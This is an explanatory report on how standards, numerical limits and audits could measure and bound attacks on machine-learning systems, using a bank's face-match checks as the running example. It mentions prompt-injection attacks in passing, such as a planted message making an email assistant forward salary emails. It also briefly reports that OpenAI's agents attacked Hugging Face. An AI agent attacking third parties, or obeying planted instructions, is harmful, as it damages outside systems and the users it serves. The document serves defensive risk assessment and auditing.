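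In comments on the previous edition that NIST (2020) published, one respondent called a 10% limit on successful attacks "far too high" and suggested 0.1% over at least 1,000 tests, with no more than 5% of genuine users rejected. Limiting both rates is sensible, because a supplier could otherwise meet the attack limit by rejecting nearly everybody. But 1,000 tests are too few to establish a rate of 0.1%, because even if every attack failed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%.

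For machine learning in general, a committee could adopt the separate rate for each type of attack, the focus on the worst type, and the paired rate for genuine users. Defining the types would be harder. ISO/IEC warns that even for fingerprints, current materials allow tens of thousands of species, that results don't carry over to the next set of materials, and that two laboratories may get different rates. Prompt injections are even easier to vary, since an attacker only has to rewrite some text. The standard also covers only attacks at the sensor, which would exclude a deepfake fed straight into the bank's app, although NIST has separate requirements for that.

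### Points for the attacker's effort

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, rates attacks by how much they demand of the attacker. Evaluators using its *CEM:2022* (2022) score five factors and add up the points. The table scores the reusable method for replacing the bank's camera feed, first for a hypothetical fraudster who develops it and then for someone who buys it.

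| Factor | Possible points | Developer | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 19 | 7 (two months) | 0 (a day or less) |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 6 (expert) | 0 (layman) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Access | 0 to 10 | 0 (unlimited) | 0 (unlimited) |
| Equipment | 0 to 9 | 4 (specialised) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | | 17 | 0 |

A total of 17 counts as "Moderate". If an attack at that level succeeds, the product fails the top two of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability assessment but can still pass the lower three. If an attack that scores 0 succeeds, the product fails all five. The app is the same in both columns, so an evaluator who scored only the developer would greatly overstate the bank's protection once the method was on sale.

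Common Criteria takes into account that free tools can remove the need for expertise. In slides on connected devices, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". It notes that the current approach does not really consider attacks carried out in several parts. Its comparison also covers a smartcard version that scores finding an attack separately from exploiting it. A committee writing a standard for machine learning should do the same, because attacks on models are easy to pass on.

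The points don't measure how often attacks will happen. Common Criteria says that deriving a probability from an attacker's motivation is difficult, except at the extremes, and that its point values "are not mathematically proven". It also warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit on its own, may together justify a lower rating. The bank's two models raise the same problem.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, car makers similarly rate the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low, and one permitted method uses the same kind of five-factor score, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). The final draft of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines risk by feasibility and impact, without a probability. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis, says this is because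 attackers "don't roll dice" but take the path that requires the least effort.

That is a good reason to measure effort, but the bank can't set a budget from effort alone. It also needs the number of attempts, which it can partly count from its own records, whereas a car maker designing a new model has no such records yet.

Other parts of the vehicle standard would transfer almost unchanged. ISO/SAE requires manufacturers to keep collecting information for ongoing risk assessments after release, until security support for the vehicle ends. Manufacturers use "triggers", criteria for deciding whether new security information matters to their product. A manufacturer that keeps a risk can record a "cybersecurity claim" with its justification.

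### Probabilities of equipment failure

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as an emergency shutdown system at a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that operates no more than once a year, they set these bands for the average probability of a dangerous failure when somebody needs it:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand |
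|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Functions that operate more often, or continuously, have bands per hour instead. Engineers can calculate these figures because parts such as relays and sensors wear out at fairly stable rates, which don't depend on what anyone hopes to gain from their failure.

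An attacker breaks the assumption that failures are random. Suppose a bank's face-match model wrongly accepts one mask in 1,000. If masks arrived at random, the bank could treat this like the failure rate of a relay. But a fraudster who finds a mask that works will reuse it, and nearly all of those later attempts will succeed.

IEC 61508 does not calculate software failures in this way either. It treats them as systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure each time, and it prescribes development and testing methods that become stricter at higher levels. A weakness in a trained model is much more like a software fault than a worn relay, so the bands are the least suitable part of the standard to cite as a precedent for limiting attack success rates.

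The way engineers treat shared causes of failure is a better precedent. If two shutdown valves each fail on 1% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of demands. Engineers commonly assume that some share of failures, say 10%, affects both valves, perhaps because of the same maintenance error. Both then fail on about 0.1% of demands, ten times as often. A standard for AI could likewise require an organisation to assume that models fail together unless it has tested them on the same attacks.

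### Assess, limit or disclose

A committee could use any of these methods in a requirement to assess the risk and keep revising the assessment, to stay within a numerical limit, or to publish test results with the test conditions.

A duty to assess suits a general standard because the harm from a successful attack varies widely, for example between a spam filter and a bank. Current AI standards mostly take this form, often without requiring an estimate of likelihood. The main objection is that an assessment can cost more than the expected loss. Suppose a small lender uses the same app as the bank but faces only 50 fraudulent applications a year. At a 2% success rate, it should expect one fraudulent account a year and a loss of $4,000. Repeating the bank's 1,000 tests would cost $60,000 if each test application cost $60, the same as the fraudsters' applications.

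The lender shouldn't have to run those tests. Its supplier can test the product once for all its customers, and the lender can check that the tested version and settings match its own. If a firm needs its own evaluation, a fixed-time method can keep the price predictable. EN 17640 is a European standard for such evaluations, and iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes its skill levels and estimated work for each task. A short evaluation will find fewer weaknesses, so the result should always include the time spent. For a first ranking of risks, a small firm could use the FRAME questionnaire from Shapira and colleagues.

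A numerical limit suits fewer cases than a duty to assess risk. It is suitable when many organisations use systems for the same job, the harm is similar, testers can agree on the main attacks, and somebody will keep the limit up to date. Remote identity checks come close to meeting these conditions. Unlike a duty to assess, a limit also protects people who have no say in how much risk an organisation accepts.

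Suppliers may respond to a limit by training their models on the test. NIST reduces this danger by requiring independent laboratories or similar bodies to test biometric and attack-detection algorithms periodically. It also requires organisations to assess performance in conditions substantially similar to actual use. Testers can also keep some attacks secret and develop others against the particular product, as CAISI's testers did with AgentDojo. This makes results harder to repeat exactly, so an authority enforcing the limit needs to accept some variation between laboratories.

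Limits also go out of date. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST tightened its limit on false matches between different people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved. According to NIST (2025), the previous major revision dated from 2017, and the new one took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments. Attackers could replace several generations of prompt injection techniques in that time.

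One solution is to put the duty in the standard and the numbers in a separate document that a smaller group can revise. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, does something similar with its guidance on rating attacks against certain hardware devices, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*. Version 1.2 appeared in August 2023, and version 2 followed 18 months later, in 2025. Eighteen months is still slow for attacks on language models, but it is much shorter than eight years. However, fewer people may notice or comment when the smaller group relaxes a number.

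A duty to disclose is most useful when readers can act on what they learn. A bank choosing between two face-match suppliers could compare their results, provided both describe how they tested. Disclosure does little for someone whose name a fraudster uses to open an account, because that person never chose the bank.

Disclosure can also help attackers. In ISO/IEC's example, anyone who learned about the tenth species could defeat the first system every time. The supplier could publish the worst rate, the number of species and the attackers' budget, and share the materials and method only with auditors. A fraudster could still use the published rates to pick the weakest bank. That risk is limited for an app that anyone can download, since fraudsters can already compare banks by trying their apps, but it is greater for an internal system that outsiders can't try.

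NIST uses all three forms for identity services. Organisations must assess security and privacy risks, meet the limits, and publish their biometric and document test results, though a summary of the biometric results is enough. NIST's slides *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* also list suspected and confirmed fraud rates as measures to evaluate continuously. Combining these requirements makes sense because a fall in measured attack success is little reassurance if confirmed fraud is rising.

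### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any standard. "Operator" means the organisation that puts the system into use.

> **Attack risk in deployment (illustrative clause)**
>
> 1. The operator shall keep a current map of the models, rules and people whose decisions can cause or prevent each stated harm, including fallback routes.
> 2. For each attack path, the operator shall report the share of simulated attackers who caused the harm, with a 95% confidence interval. The operator shall give a separate rate for each type of attack and state the attackers' knowledge and their budget of attempts, time, money and computing power. If the operator has not tested a path, it shall give an estimate and the reasons for it.
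> 3. The operator shall estimate the yearly loss as a range, describe a severe but plausible year, and separately report harm to people outside the organisation.
> 4. The operator shall set in advance the events and thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and a deadline for completing it. The triggers shall include a new model version, a new tool or data source, a relevant published attack and a significant change in the number of attempts.
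> 5. A named person with authority to stop the system shall accept or reject the residual risk in writing, with reasons and a date for the next decision.
> 6. The operator shall give the results under provision 2 to customers who rely on the system. It may withhold details that would help someone repeat an attack, but shall show them to an auditor.

Provision 1 would make the bank include its video call as well as its two models.

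Provision 2 counts attackers who cause the harm, rather than single attempts that fool a model. It requires a budget because the rate means little without one. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare the attacker's effort to the "work factor" in ordinary computer security, the computation needed to break a system.

The budget also shows how far the testers went. According to FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, evaluators in Sweden's Common Criteria scheme who test a product against one category of attacker also report the remaining vulnerabilities that someone in the next category up could exploit. An AI operator could similarly report any attack that worked once the testers exceeded their budget. A director who sees that an attack failed within 25 attempts but succeeded on the 30th would probably not rely much on a limit of 25.

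Provision 3 includes a severe year so that the bank would have to report the possible $64 million loss from the reusable method as well as its range for ordinary fraud. But an operator could interpret "severe but plausible" loosely and choose a mild scenario. A committee could reduce this problem by listing scenarios for each industry, such as a method that works 80% of the time and goes unnoticed for three months.

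The clause leaves the thresholds and deadline in provision 4 to the operator, because 125 attempts a week may be alarming for one bank and normal for another. The operator must write them down in advance, so that nobody can raise a threshold to avoid an inconvenient reassessment. For published attacks, an operator could use the vehicle standard's triggers and first decide whether the attack could apply to its system. Otherwise, a company with a spam filter might have to start a new assessment every week.

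The clause sets no numerical limit. A committee responsible for a particular use could add one in a separate annex and require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it. If the limit were 7%, a supplier whose system let through 3 of 50 masks could not claim compliance just because its measured rate was 6%. It would have to run more tests or improve the system. This rule favours suppliers that can afford large samples, so the annex should let small suppliers pool their tests if they use the same model in the same way.

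A signature from someone who has never read the assessment can easily satisfy Provision 5. Requiring the signer to have authority to stop the system at least rules out junior employees, and requiring reasons gives an auditor something to question. The signer can reasonably accept a $400,000 loss on the bank's behalf, but has a much weaker claim to accept months of trouble on behalf of the people whose names fraudsters use. A limit set by someone outside the bank is therefore most justified for that harm.

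## Auditing the risk assessment

A director who signs off on a yearly loss of $400,000 relies on figures that the bank's own staff produced. An auditor checks whether those figures are complete, are supported by sound evidence and describe the system that customers use now. The order of the checks matters because an early mistake can make the later work useless. For example, repeating 300 tests on a model the bank has already replaced would not help the auditor assess next year's fraud.

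### Scope, paths and inputs

The auditor first agrees in writing which harms, period and routes to a new account the audit will cover. They then record the version of each model, its threshold, the app release and the limit on retries, and compare these with a day's live results. If the bank finished its assessment in March and its vendor replaced the face-match model in June, the March tests covered a system the bank no longer uses, and the auditor should report this before going further.

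Next, the auditor traces each harm back to its attack paths, preferably drawing their own map before seeing the bank's. Past frauds are a good check on both maps. If 3 of 20 confirmed frauds came through the tool that support staff use to fix failed applications, and the bank's map doesn't show that tool, the assessment has left out a path that fraudsters already use.

The auditor then checks where each number in the calculation came from.

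| Input | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 attempts a year | Rejected applications and frauds discovered later | The bank counted people, but its testers counted applications |
| 2% success rate | The test plan and raw results, including abandoned runs | Gaps in the numbering of the runs |
| $4,000 net loss per account | Ledger entries for a sample of frauds | The bank counted recoveries before the money arrived |
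| 5% yearly chance of a reusable method | Who chose the figure, when and why | Somebody changed it after seeing the budget |

The last row deserves the most time. Doubling the 5% would add $3.2 million to the expected yearly loss, compared with $400,000 for doubling the 2%. Auditors can test the success rate, so they may concentrate on it too much. They can't test the 5%, but they can check how much a decision depends on it. For example, the early-discovery system was worth buying at any yearly chance above about 0.8%.

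### Repeating a sample of the tests

The bank claims that 2% of fraudulent applications succeed. The auditor runs 300 comparable trials, which means the same mix of attacks, the same definition of success and the same version of the app. If the claim is true, about 6 should succeed, give or take some luck. For independent trials, the probability of exactly k successes is:

P(k) = C(300, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(300 − k)

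Here C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 300. Adding up the results for k = 12, 13, 14 and so on gives about 2%. If the claim were true, an auditor would see 12 or more successes in only about one audit in fifty.

Suppose 12 attacks succeed. The auditor may conclude that this result would be unusual if the claim were true. The estimated success rate from the repeat test alone is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1% to 6.9%. At 4%, the bank's expected loss from ordinary fraud would be $800,000 a year, twice what the director signed for. That justifies asking the bank for an explanation and more tests.

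The chance that the claim is true also depends on how often such claims are false, so the auditor cannot conclude that it is only 2%. Suppose that the claimed rate of 2% is correct in 900 of 1,000 audits, and that the true rate is 4% in the other 100. About 18 audits in the first group and 54 in the second will find twelve or more successes and raise an alarm. The claim would be correct in a quarter of these 72 audits.

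The 12 successes also do not show that the bank was dishonest. The bank estimated its 2% rate from 20 successes in 1,000 applications. The two tests together produced 32 successes in 1,300 trials. If the true rate was the same throughout, the chance that 12 or more of the 32 would fall among the auditor's 300 trials is between 4% and 5%, so the disagreement is less surprising than the first calculation suggests. The auditor's testers may also have been more skilled than the bank's, or may have used a trick that became public after the bank's tests. In either case, the two sets of trials would not be comparable.

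Six successes in 300 trials match the claimed 2% rate exactly, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the auditor can report only that the result is consistent with 2%. If the true rate were 4%, a test of this size would still produce fewer than 12 successes about 46% of the time. With 1,000 trials and a threshold of 30 successes, the auditor would catch a doubled rate about 95% of the time, with roughly the same risk of a false alarm as the smaller test. At $60 an application, the larger test would cost $60,000 instead of $18,000.

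The auditor should fix the number of trials and the threshold before starting. Checking after every trial and stopping when the result looks bad will push the false-alarm rate far above 2%.

Repeating the bank's attacks only checks the bank's figure, so the auditor should also reserve part of the budget for new attacks. The auditor should report their success rate separately, because if they were added to the 300, the result would no longer be comparable with the bank's 2%.

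### Monitoring records and triggers

An auditor who inspects monitoring records needs to check that they are complete by comparing the bank's own log with an outside count. If the vendor billed the bank for 20,000 face matches and the log contains 18,500, someone has to explain the other 1,500. They may be harmless retries or applications that the bank never recorded.

The auditor should also trace some cases from the log to what eventually happened to the account, and some confirmed frauds back to their entries in the log. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 recommend tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, according to The National Law Review. The agencies intended the logs for incidents, but they are just as useful to an auditor, who otherwise has to trust that nobody altered the records before the audit.

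To check the triggers, the auditor lists the events that should have led to a reassessment and looks for a reassessment after each one, because a list of reassessments would show only the triggers that worked. Suppose that in one year the vendor changed its model twice, researchers published one relevant attack, and attempts exceeded the bank's weekly limit of 125 once. The auditor should find four dated reassessments, or a written reason for each missing one.

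Auditors should then check how the organization responded to the reassessment. When the new face-match model raised the estimated attack success rate from 4.4% to 8.2%, the expected loss rose from $880,000 to $1.64 million a year. Someone with the authority to stop the system should have seen the higher loss figure and either accepted it or acted. If nobody did, the reassessment failed, even if its arithmetic was correct.

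### Management systems and products

Few formal audits do all of this. An audit of a management system examines whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, whereas a product test examines how one version of a system behaves. An organisation can pass the audit while its system fails the test. The reverse can also happen, since a bank with poor procedures might still have bought a robust app.

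ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations' management systems to ISO/IEC 42001. These requirements add to the general rules for such bodies in ISO/IEC 17021-1. They cover conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, how long an audit should take, remote audits, and surveillance after certification. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, can use the standard as their criteria.

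The standard has a clause on access to the client's documentation but none devoted to attacking a model. An auditor certifying the bank would read its risk assessment, interview the people who wrote it and look for records showing that they followed their own process, but would not normally test the app with a forged passport.

Certifying a product is a separate activity, under ISO/IEC 17065. ISO notes that a product scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests, which saves the supplier money, but someone still has to test the product.

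The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of the high-risk system itself, by one of two main routes. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No outside auditor takes part, so nobody gains new access. Under Article 43 of the Act's 2024 text, most of the uses listed in Annex III follow this route, including credit assessment, employment and education.

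The other route involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. The provider of a high-risk biometric system must use one unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, in which case it can choose internal control. Medical devices and other products in Annex I follow the procedures in their own legislation.

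Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, the provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data. The body can demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons.

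An auditor repeating a fraud test needs the right to run tests more than access to the model's parameters, because fraudsters see only the app. Access to parameters matters more when the auditor wants to know how well an attacker with inside knowledge could do. In either case, the Act would probably not require the bank to have an outside auditor, because the bank's account-opening check is probably not high-risk and a credit model would go through internal control.

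### Illinois, California and the White House accord

Newer audit arrangements in the United States focus on the companies that build the most capable models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in 2026 as *Public Act 104-0538*, requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the frontier laws of California and New York don't require such an audit.

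The bill's engrossed text, which predates the enacted version, defines a large frontier developer as a company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

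The developer must give the auditor all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies, or it may limit note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This is mainly an audit of compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section, which includes following a safety framework that the developer writes, with thresholds it sets itself. The provision does not require the auditor to attack the model. The framework also concerns only catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The bank's worst year, at $64 million, would fall far short of the $1 billion threshold even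 if a frontier model had caused the damage.

California regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the law, which requires a state agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law for an AI system or model. The law does not require organisations to have an audit, and the registry must state that listing is not an endorsement.

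Its companion, SB 813, sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The industry group BSA welcomed amendments clarifying that developers and deployers don't have to use these organisations, but still considered the bill premature.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The companies commit to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended",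 according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

That could include real tests, but the companies have not committed to any particular kind. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document does not name a common auditor or a single method, so two signatories could both report a successful audit after doing very different amounts of work.

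None of these arrangements requires an ordinary deployer to have its risk assessment audited. AB 1405 comes closest, since a bank that commissions an audit of its compliance with California's AI rules would have to hire a registered auditor. Otherwise, deployers benefit only indirectly, from audits of developers. A company whose email assistant runs on a frontier model will be able to read the developer's published Illinois audit, but it is unlikely to include how often a planted message gets the assistant to forward salary emails.

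### How audits fail

Customers can easily mistake an organisation's certificate for proof about its model. Suppose a vendor answers the bank's question about deepfakes by sending its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Even if the certificate is genuine and the vendor is well run, the bank still doesn't know the attack success rate. It should ask for a test report that names the product, version, settings and date. Finding out that the vendor has no such report would also be useful.

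A test environment can differ from the live one in ways that raise or lower the result. A copy of the bank's app with no retry limit would make fraud look easier than it is, and one without the video call would leave out a route of attack. The auditor can submit the same 100 pictures to both versions and compare the scores. If they differ, results from the copy may not apply to customers. It is better still to run some of the attacks on the live app without warning the fraud team, provided a manager has agreed and the accounts can't move real money.

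If a vendor releases a new model every two months, an annual audit tests only one version in six. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system can otherwise last up to four years. A cheaper remedy is to have each audit result expire when the version changes, run a short repeat test at every release, and do the full audit once a year.

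The hardest problem is that the audited organisation usually chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois rule against paying by result removes the most direct incentive to favour the client, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still want next year's contract. AB 1405 goes further in some respects. It bars auditors from reviewing systems they helped to build, and from assigning anyone who had a major role in the audited work as the client's employee in the past 12 months. The final law bars auditors from taking a job with the client only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired afterwards has a reason to be lenient. An earlier version of the bill extended that ban to 12 months after the audit.

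Evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher. In a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution.

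The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. A chimney's emissions are also easier to re-measure than an attack success rate, because two honest teams of attackers may get different results. An industry body or regulator could still apply the design to identity checks by collecting fees from all the banks and assigning the testers itself. A bank acting alone can have its board, rather than the team that runs the app, appoint the auditor for a fixed term.

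Even an auditor with no wish to please its client may depend on the client for access. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the research organisation METR investigated. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Few outsiders could have paid for that much computing themselves, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong. One safeguard, based on the US agencies' practices, is to cross-check important facts with people and with models from a different family.

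AB 1405 requires auditors to describe anything in scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. If the face-match vendor refused to share its logs, the bank's auditor should report the refusal next to the 2% figure, where the director who signs off on the loss will read it.
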